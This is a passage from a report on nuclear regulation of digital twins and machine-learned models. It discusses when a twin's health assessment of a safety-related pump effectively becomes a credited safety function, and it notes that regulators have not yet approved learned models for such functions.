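The boundary between advice and a credited function is also not always clear. Chen and colleagues expect that advanced monitoring could replace periodic maintenance checks with continuous ones. If technicians postpone inspecting a safety-related pump because a twin indicates that it is healthy, the plant's safety partly depends on the twin, even though the twin never sends a control signal. A regulator could require the analysis to assume that the twin is wrong, but the plant would then lose much of the benefit of using it.

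None of the regulators' documents described here reports the approval of a learned model for a credited safety function. They are not a complete record of licensing decisions, but they suggest that regulators are at an early stage in considering such approvals. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that experience with AI in nuclear safety applications was limited. UT Austin describes an $18.5 million Texas programme whose participants are still trying to understand how to approach the NRC about licensing control systems that use twins. The closest precedent is still from 2000, when the NRC accepted the general concept of on-line sensor monitoring but not its algorithms.
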